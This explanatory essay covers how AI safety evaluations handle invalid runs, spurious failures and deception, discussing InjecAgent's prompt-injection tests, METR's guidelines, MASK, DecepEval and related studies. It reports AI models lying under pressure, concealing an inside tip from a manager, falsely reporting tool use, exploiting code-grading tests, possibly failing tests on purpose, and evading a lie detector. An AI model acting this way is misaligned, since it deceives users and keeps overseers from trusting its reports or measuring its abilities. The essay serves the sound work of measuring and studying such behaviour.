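Bounds for missing runs are simple to calculate because they are the best and worst cases. Wang and colleagues calculated them for InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. The share of valid outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100% across 22 models and tended to be lower for weaker models.

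Suppose 38.7% of a model's outputs are valid and the attack succeeds in 20% of those. If every invalid output would have been harmless, the rate of successful attacks is

0.387 × 0.20 = 8%

If every invalid output would have been a successful attack, the remaining 61.3% of runs count too, and the rate is

0.387 × 0.20 + 0.613 = 69%

If every invalid output were repaired, attacks would succeed in somewhere between 8% and 69% of runs. The gap between these bounds always equals the share of outputs that are invalid, so testing the model on more items won't narrow it unless that share falls. The lower bound is also the rate at which attacks actually succeeded across all runs.

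Only 116 of Llama-3.1-8B's 300 outputs (38.7%) were valid. Attacks succeeded in 68% of those, a much worse result than the hypothetical model's. Across all 300 outputs, the attack success rate would be 26% if every attack with an invalid output had failed, and 88% if every one had succeeded. All of o3-mini's outputs were valid, and attacks succeeded in 12.7%. Because this is below Llama's lower bound, we can be sure that o3-mini resisted these attacks better, whatever Llama's invalid outputs would have contained.

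Other comparisons remain unresolved. Attacks succeeded in 6.0% of GPT-4.1-nano's valid outputs and 13.2% of GPT-4.1's, but the bounds of 5.0% to 22.3% for GPT-4.1-nano and 12.3% to 19.0% for GPT-4.1 overlap. GPT-4.1-nano had 52 invalid outputs and GPT-4.1 had 20, and this difference might account for all of the smaller model's apparent safety advantage.

An analyst can narrow the bounds by making an assumption about the invalid runs. If she assumes that a repaired run would be at most twice as likely to be vulnerable as a valid one, the upper bound for the hypothetical model falls from 69% to 32%. The narrower range is only as reliable as that assumption, but readers can see the assumption and disagree with it, which they can't do when the analyst drops the invalid runs from the average.

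### Failures that should not reassure anyone

In its 2024 elicitation guidelines, METR told evaluators to fix many failures before treating them as reassuring. Models have changed a great deal since then, but the reasoning still applies. A failure is poor evidence of safety if someone with access to the model could easily undo it. A criminal may fine-tune a stolen model, and users of a public one will try many prompts. A developer might even have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test.

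The guidelines call a failure spurious if a small amount of training, a better harness or a bug fix would remove it, and if the fix would also work on nearly all other tasks. Examples include a program that cuts off the task instructions, a model that can't keep to a simple format, a model that submits its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left, and ethical refusals. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical concept or loses track of information from earlier in the task. METR also describes trade-offs, where a fix would help on one task but might hurt on others, as when a model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget.

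Evaluators following these guidelines first try to fix all of these problems on a set of practice tasks. During the actual test, they leave real failures alone but must deal with every spurious one, either by fixing the problem and rerunning the task, by correcting the mistake and letting the model continue from there, or by counting the run as a success. They can treat trade-offs the same way, or leave those that remain after a reasonable attempt to fix them on the practice tasks.

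Suppose a model makes 100 attempts to break into a network. It succeeds in 15, fails in 40 for real reasons and fails in 45 for spurious ones. The raw success rate is 15%. Dropping the spurious failures raises it to 15 out of 55, or 27%, and counting them as successes raises it to 60%. Rerunning them would give a figure somewhere between 15% and 60%. Correcting for incompetence makes this model look more dangerous because METR's correction estimates what the model could do without its basic failures. In the 2024 persuasion experiment, the correction eliminated the advantage of larger models because the researchers subtracted what those models gained by having fewer basic failures.

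The guidelines also treat refusals in the opposite way to FUSE, which gives refusals a high defence score. Both approaches are reasonable, because FUSE measures what an outsider can get through the company's service, while METR wanted to know what someone could get from the model if they were able to retrain it.

METR's method depends on correctly judging which failures are easy to fix. The guidelines suggest that a spurious bad habit should recur in the same direction, and that an attentive person without expert knowledge should be able to spot and correct it. METR had not tested whether failures divide this way and described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

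METR now does most of its troubleshooting before the main test. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff choose a harness and fix spurious failures on a small set of practice tasks. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. They restart runs when the infrastructure breaks, check that the model had enough budget, and have several people review any run that looks like cheating. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

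Repairing an evaluation tends to bias its results upward, because evaluators tend to look for faults only in the runs that failed. METR reviewed failures by an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found seven faulty tasks. Leaving them out raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this "a highly biased procedure", since nobody had looked for faults that might have made other tasks too easy. The bias is tolerable when estimating the most a model could do, but is more of a problem when comparing two models if one has received more repair than the other. In this case, leaving out the tasks raised GPT-5's time horizon by the same proportion, about 28%, so the comparison between the two models still held.

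The 2024 guidelines also guard against the opposite abuse. Evaluators have some discretion over which runs to exclude or repeat, and a developer could use it to throw out successful runs. The guidelines therefore require that exclusions not lower the total score, and they treat a significantly lower score after exclusions as evidence of gaming.

### Harmless versions of harmful tasks

Llama-3.1-8B, which produced the fewest valid outputs on InjecAgent, had the best safety score of 18 models on AgentHarm, at 0.89 out of 1. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and as Wang and colleagues point out, a failed attempt counts as safe. We can't tell from the score alone whether Llama refused these tasks or tried them and failed.

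One way to tell whether an agent was unwilling or unable to do a harmful task is to pair the task with a harmless one that needs the same skills. If the harmful task is to find a stranger's home address and order a threatening delivery, the harmless one might be to find a museum's address and order flowers. An agent that completes only the harmless task was probably unwilling to do the harmful one, while an agent that completes neither may lack the skills.

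Suppose the two invented agents now attempt 100 such pairs:

| Outcome | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Completes both versions | 10 | 27 |
| Completes only the harmless version | 10 | 63 |
| Completes neither | 80 | 10 |

The older agent leaves 90 harmful tasks undone, and inability could explain 80 of them. The newer agent leaves 73 undone, and inability could explain only 10. Much of the older agent's apparent safety could therefore disappear if it became more competent. If both agents became able to do these tasks and kept completing the same share of the harmful tasks they can do, the older agent would complete 40 more (50% of 80) and the newer agent only 3 more (30% of 10).

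Pairing works only if the harmful and harmless versions are equally difficult. This is achievable for searching the web and placing an order, but much harder for making a nerve agent, because a harmless synthesis that required all the same skills would be nearly as hazardous to teach, and an easier one would overstate the model's ability. If the harmful version also requires avoiding detection, a model may fail it for lack of skill and appear to have refused.

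The ordinary phone tasks in the study by Tang and colleagues are a looser check of the same sort. Their 7,168 steps of everyday phone use show that AutoGLM is weak in general, but not whether it could have closed a particular deceptive pop-up.

Comparing matched tasks also relies on the agent trying its best on the harmless version. A model that suspected it was being tested and deliberately did badly on both versions would appear in the bottom row of the table, among the agents that are merely incompetent.

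## Deception: separating dishonesty from ignorance and from skill

Lying takes some competence, because only someone who knows the truth can knowingly contradict it. A small language model that gives the wrong boiling point for mercury may be ignorant, while a large model that gives the same wrong figure may know the correct one. A test that marks answers only as true or false treats the two models alike, and its scores rise as models learn more facts, whether or not they become more honest. Controlling for knowledge can therefore reveal a trend in lying, whereas controlling for competence in the 2024 persuasion experiment made a trend disappear.

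### How MASK tells a lie from a mistake

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement that contradicts one's own belief, with the intent that someone accept it as true. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the American poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The procedure has three steps:

1. **Elicit the belief.** An evaluator asks the model about the proposition three times, with nothing at stake. For yes-or-no propositions, two related questions check that the answer fits with the model's other answers. If the answers conflict, the model counts as having no belief.
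2. **Apply pressure.** In a separate conversation, the model gets a role or a task that gives it a reason to say something false. It might have to speak for a company with an embarrassing secret, or continue a draft that already contains falsehoods.
3. **Compare.** A second language model reduces each reply to a plain value, such as "yes" or "11.4%". If the value under pressure differs from the belief, the reply is a lie.

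Suppose the pressuring prompt tells the model to act as a publicist for the San Diego Zoo, and a visitor asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.

| The model's belief | What it tells the visitor | Judged against the facts | Judged by MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mammoths | No mammoths | True | Honest |
| No mammoths | Mammoths | False | Lie |
| Mammoths | Mammoths | False | Honest |
| Mammoths | No mammoths | True | Lie |
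| Inconsistent | Mammoths | False | No belief, so no lie |

A model that sincerely believes the claim about mammoths is wrong but honest. MASK compares each statement with the model's own belief instead of the facts, so it controls for knowledge one example at a time and needs no regression. It measures accuracy separately, by comparing the belief with the facts.

On 150 hand-labelled examples, MASK's automated verdicts agreed with the researchers' labels 86.4% of the time. The researchers assumed intent to mislead from the scenario, and MASK does not test for it. As a check, they took GPT-4o out of its role afterwards and asked whether it had lied. Its answers matched MASK's verdicts in 83.6% of the cases where it had been clearly honest or dishonest.

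### Accuracy rises with scale and honesty does not

Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of +87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. A truthfulness test based on accuracy would have shown steady improvement across the same models.

The honesty score behind the second figure is one minus the share of examples on which a model lies. A model therefore gets full credit when it evades the question or has no belief, which helps small models. Ren and colleagues publish full results for the Qwen2.5 family, which show this effect. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

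| Parameters | Accuracy | Honest | Lie | Lies as a share of clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.8% | 15.9% | 15.4% | 49% |
| 1.5 billion | 28.8% | 25.7% | 26.9% | 51% |
| 3 billion | 46.8% | 30.7% | 33.8% | 52% |
| 7 billion | 51.6% | 28.9% | 39.0% | 57% |
| 14 billion | 64.4% | 26.5% | 47.7% | 64% |
| 32 billion | 63.7% | 28.7% | 43.9% | 60% |
| 72 billion | 66.0% | 23.2% | 49.2% | 68% |

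The largest model lies 3.2 times as often as the smallest, but it is also honest more often, because it more often has a belief and gives a definite answer. Clear answers, meaning honest replies and lies together, rose from 31% of examples to 72%, a factor of 2.3. Lies as a share of clear answers rose by a factor of only 1.4. Most of the raw increase in lying within this family therefore comes from larger models giving more clear answers, and a smaller part comes from a greater readiness to lie.

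Ren and colleagues made a similar correction by dropping the examples on which a model had no belief. The negative correlation with compute weakened but remained. They also tried a stricter measure that counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten runs of the same prompt. They found no correlation on that measure after dropping the same examples.

Dropping examples has the same drawback described for failed runs, because each model keeps a different set. The obscure facts that only large models know may be easier to lie about than famous ones. Still, it is safe to conclude that scale did not make these models more honest, though whether it made them less honest depends on how honesty is measured.

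### Newer models

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of an independent project, describes results for seven newer models but does not yet name them or give figures. Accuracy still rises with compute. Most of the new models also follow the old honesty trend, with several on or below the trend line. But two are far more honest than the trend predicts, and both are at or near the top in accuracy.

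*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) found the old pattern with a different test, in which models estimate figures from hospital data. The models most accurate under neutral wording, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, also shifted their estimates most when a prompt pressed them to. Newer models tended to be more accurate and more compliant.

Other results suggest the opposite. *smarter models lie less*, a forum post, compared honesty scores from MASK's public leaderboard with scores on general benchmarks. Honesty correlated at 0.52 with ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, and at 0.47 with LiveBench, which averages many kinds of task. The correlation with Humanity's Last Exam was only 0.15, with an interval that included zero.

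A difference between the two samples could explain the change of sign. Ren and colleagues included many small open models, so their sample covered a very wide range of compute. The post could use only models that also appeared on the other leaderboards, and among well-known commercial models the developer's post-training may matter more than size. Scores vary widely among the most capable models. On Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard, last updated in September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.3% with extended thinking and an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.9%. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3%, while most of the others scored around 45%.

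The pattern has held for accuracy, and for honesty it has held for many recent models but not all. The exceptions show that a very capable model can score well on honesty, but it might be less honest outside the test. As the forum post points out, a capable model may also be better at recognising a fictional scenario and behaving well in it.

### Lying as obedience

Larger models might lie more under pressure because they are better at doing what a prompt asks. Some of MASK's prompts come close to ordering the lie. Scale AI calls a prompt direct if it explicitly asks the model to contradict its belief, and reports that 15% to 25% of prompts are direct in most categories, rising to about half of those that ask for disinformation. Instruction following would then be a mediator:

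training compute → instruction following → lies under pressure

A false press release deceives its readers whether or not the model was following instructions, so a company deciding whether to let the model write press releases should not adjust for instruction following. The adjustment is useful only for testing whether larger models are more prone to deceive for reasons other than following instructions.

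Ren and colleagues did not test this explanation, so the predictions below are inferences. If obedience is responsible, the trend towards lying should be much steeper for direct prompts than for indirect ones. It should also reverse when the evaluator adds an instruction to be honest, because larger models would obey that instruction better too. Training a model to follow instructions, using only harmless ones, should make it lie more under pressure. If none of this happened, obedience would be a poor explanation.

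Ren and colleagues tested an instruction to be honest, but only on two small models from an older family. Honesty rose by 12.2 percentage points for Llama-2-7B and 8.8 for Llama-2-13B. The larger model improved less, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) allows a rough comparison, because it reports scores on IFEval, the test of obeying explicit instructions, for eight models whose lying rates appear in the MASK results. Among the three Qwen2.5 models, instruction following and lying rise together, as the obedience explanation predicts, but both also rise with model size. Llama-3.1-405B, however, follows instructions better than the 70-billion-parameter version (84.8% against 80.2%) and lies less (28.0% against 43.5%). Across all eight models, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score without extended thinking,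 the rank correlation between instruction following and lying is 0.24, which is weak, and eight models are too few to show whether the two are related. IFEval also tests obedience to harmless demands, such as a word limit, which may have little to do with agreeing to lie.

Experiments that change one feature of the prompt at a time are more informative. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, placed two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, in the role of an automated trader that has acted on an inside tip and must report to a manager. Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favoured the concealing answer before it chose an answer.

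In one comparison, every prompt gave the trader a reason to conceal the tip, and some also spelled out the tactic of attributing the trade to public analysis. Spelling out the tactic raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, so much of the deception in such scenarios may come from the script in the prompt. Another comparison varied whether the manager already knew about the tip. Both models favoured concealment more when the manager did not know, by 33 points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. The manager's knowledge should make no difference to a model that merely follows a script, so this looks more like deception proper. However, the size of this effect depended heavily on wording, and for Qwen it fell to one point when the question was framed negatively.

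The two models are about the same size, so the experiment cannot explain the trend across model sizes. Running it on small and large models from one family would show whether larger models respond more strongly to the script, to what the listener knows, or to both.

### The skill of deceiving

A model that is willing to deceive may still be bad at it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, say that to deceive strategically, a system must have an objective, represent that misleading someone would advance it, and choose the misleading output for that reason. To succeed, the system must also work out what the other person believes, keep its story consistent with what that person can check, and know enough about its own situation to tell when anyone is watching. Phuong and colleagues (2025) tested such abilities with evaluations of stealth (getting round oversight)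 and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in).

These are ordinary abilities put to a bad use. A tutor has to work out what a pupil believes, and a project manager has to plan several steps ahead. Suppose an evaluator averages three tests, one each for planning, modelling other people's beliefs and situational awareness. Each has a correlation of 0.9 with general ability, and the tests have nothing else in common. General ability then explains

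0.81 / (0.81 + 0.19/3) = 93%

of the variation between models in the average. Removing a general capability score would leave 7%, and that remainder would consist of the peculiarities of the three tests. It would not be a purer measure of deceptive skill. Shi and colleagues write that the risk from strategic deception is "bounded only by model capabilities", which is a good reason to leave those capabilities in the score.

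A narrower correction, removing the effect of memorised facts, would still make tests of situational awareness more valid. A model may answer questions about itself correctly because it has memorised facts about language models, without being able to use them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and found that tests of situational awareness had not separated self-knowledge from memorisation. It rated the evidence for situational awareness "weakly implausible" and the evidence for strategic deception "weakly plausible".

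Larger models may well be more skilled at deception. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) lists situational awareness among the traits reported to rise with scale, but notes that the study behind this finding had no series of models differing only in size. The same survey cites a result in which deception that evaded a lie detector fell from 34% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 14% in the largest. A larger model can be better at deceiving and still deceive less under a particular kind of oversight.

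Honesty scores are a poor guide to skill for the same reason. *Lies We Can See* (2026) had 12 models play a game in which a hidden imposter must avoid detection, and compared each model's win rate as the imposter with its MASK score. It found no significant correlation, but with 12 models only a correlation of about 0.58 or more would have been significant, so it could easily have missed a moderate one. Still, a model could refuse to mislead a customer and play an excellent imposter without contradiction, since everyone in the game has agreed to the lying.

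### Deception in professional tasks

*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests nine recent models as agents in 28 professional settings, from clinical trials to financial compliance. Each of its 1,532 tasks has two versions with the same facts, tools and materials, but one adds a temptation, such as a reward for a good result or a reviewer who won't check. The agent always receives the relevant facts, so ignorance can't explain a false statement such as claiming to have downloaded a file after a tool reported that it doesn't exist.

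This design compares each model with itself, so it needs no proxy for general ability. Temptation raised the rate of deception for every model in every kind of task, by 42 percentage points on average. The table gives the rates for five of the nine models, first in the neutral version and then under temptation.

| Model | Reporting on tool use | Coding | Long projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6-Sol | 2% → 37% | 2% → 32% | 2% → 48% |
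| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% → 67% | 13% → 28% | 55% → 97% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9% → 36% | 20% → 64% | 58% → 83% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6% → 55% | 5% → 40% | 3% → over 99% |
| GLM 5.3-Flash | 5% → 27% | 2% → 11% | 33% → 94% |

Xu and colleagues then compared these rates with the models' scores on outside benchmarks for each kind of work. In tool use, more capable models generally deceived less under temptation, while in coding they tended weakly to deceive more. In long projects, so many rates were close to 100% that the test could barely distinguish the models. An evaluator who adjusted all three sets of rates for one general capability score would be assuming that deception varies with capability in the same way in each, which these data don't support.

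Claude Haiku 4.5 deceived more than the larger Claude Opus 5 in tool use and long projects, but much less in coding. The coding result may partly reflect a difference in skill. A false report in tool use or a long project takes no special ability, but deception in coding includes exploiting the tests that grade the code, which a model that is weak at programming may not be able to do. To find out whether skill explains the coding result, an evaluator could show both models a working exploit and see whether they use it.

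Models of similar capability also deceived at very different rates. GLM 5.3-Flash and GPT 5.6-Sol have similar scores on the benchmark for long projects, yet under temptation one deceived in 94% of cases and the other in 48%. Adjusting for that benchmark could not remove this gap, which probably comes from how the developers trained the models.

Xu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 with a single incentive, then added pressure, conflicting demands and an opportunity to escape detection. Deception fell from 58.7% to 19.3%, while outright refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. A model that became more obedient as prompts pushed harder would have deceived more and refused less. With all four temptations present, the manipulation was probably obvious, and many replies contained safety warnings. The experiment covered one model and one order of adding the temptations.

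### Apparent deception on harmless prompts

MASK and DecepEval both give the model a reason to deceive. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du et al., 2025) uses logic puzzles to look for deception without such a reason. Each puzzle lists, in shuffled order, who can contact whom. The links form a chain of people with one link missing. The model has to say whether the first person can reach the last, and the right answer is no. It then gets an easier question about a shorter stretch of the chain that contains the same gap.

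If the model misses the gap in the long question and finds it in the short one, Wu and colleagues infer that it knew about the gap and hid it. Their behaviour score is the probability of that combination. A second score, for intention, compares accuracy on broken chains with accuracy on complete ones. If a model correctly says yes to 90% of complete chains and correctly says no to 45% of broken ones, the score is ln(0.90/0.45) = 0.69, a lean towards inventing links. A model that guessed without any lean would score zero. (Both scores also average over reversed questions, to cancel out a fondness for the word "yes".)

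The study tested 16 models on chains of 3 to 80 people. Stronger models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, began to show the pattern at 20 people, whereas the weaker phi-4 showed it at 5. In weaker models, the behaviour score then fell for very long chains.

This is probably not deception. A model that never deceives but makes more mistakes on longer chains would produce the same rise and fall. At a length where it gets 40% of long questions wrong and every short one right, its behaviour score is 0.40. At a much greater length, where it has to guess on both long and short questions, the score falls to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviour score alone cannot rule out a lack of ability.

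The argument that the models are deceptive relies on the combination of the two scores, which tend to be high in the same models, because random mistakes would not be biased in one direction. But mistakes often are biased, as when a model loses track of eighty names and assumes that such a long chain is complete. Shkolnikov makes this objection and adds that the models have nothing to gain from misleading anyone, and that the answer to an easy question does not reveal what a model believed during a hard one. MASK's method of eliciting beliefs is less vulnerable to this last problem because it asks about the same proposition with and without pressure and doesn't change the difficulty.

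### Equal difficulty or equal distance from the limit

Even if the pattern is only a kind of error, it raises a general problem. The comparison between a strong and a weak model can depend on whether both get the same tasks or tasks equally far beyond their own limits. Suppose a weak model can handle chains of up to 5 people and a strong one chains of up to 20. Neither gives misleading answers within its limit, and each gives them 30% of the time at twice its limit. On chains of 10 people, the weak model misleads in 30% of cases and the strong one never does. If the strong model gets chains of 40 instead, both mislead in 30% of cases.

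Comparing models at equal difficulty is right for a customer with a particular job. If the job involves chains of 10 people, the strong model is more trustworthy because it is more competent, and adjusting for competence would hide that advantage.

Comparing models at equal distance from their limits is better for measuring propensity, because it shows how each model behaves when it can no longer do what someone wants. It also matters for forecasts, because people give stronger models harder work. If customers start bringing the strong model chains of 40 people, its advantage disappears. The rate of misleading answers in actual use could then stay the same for years while results improved on every test of fixed difficulty.

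The limit is hard to locate. In the chain puzzles, an evaluator would have to use the same answers to judge both what a model can do and whether it is deceiving, so a model that hid its ability would appear to have a lower limit. The evaluator needs a separate measure of ability, such as performance on similar problems when the model can use a program to trace the links. Without one, matching models by their limits partly matches them by the deception being studied.

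### Adjusting for propensity and for skill

To measure propensity, an evaluator should hold fixed whatever a model needs in order to have a real choice between honesty and deception. MASK controls for knowledge, and DecepEval controls for the facts of the task. Comparing models on tasks equally far from the limits of their ability would control for difficulty. These controls act on individual examples or on the design of the test. Subtracting a general capability score is cruder, because more capable models have more to lie about in MASK, fewer occasions to bluff in the chain puzzles, and perhaps the means to cheat in coding tasks.

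To measure skill at deception, the evaluator should leave general ability in the score and hold willingness fixed instead. Telling every model to deceive, in a setting where it will agree to, prevents an honest model from looking like an incompetent liar. The imposter game comes close to this setup. The evaluator should remove only the abilities that real deception would not require, such as recalling memorised facts about language models or handling the game's controls.
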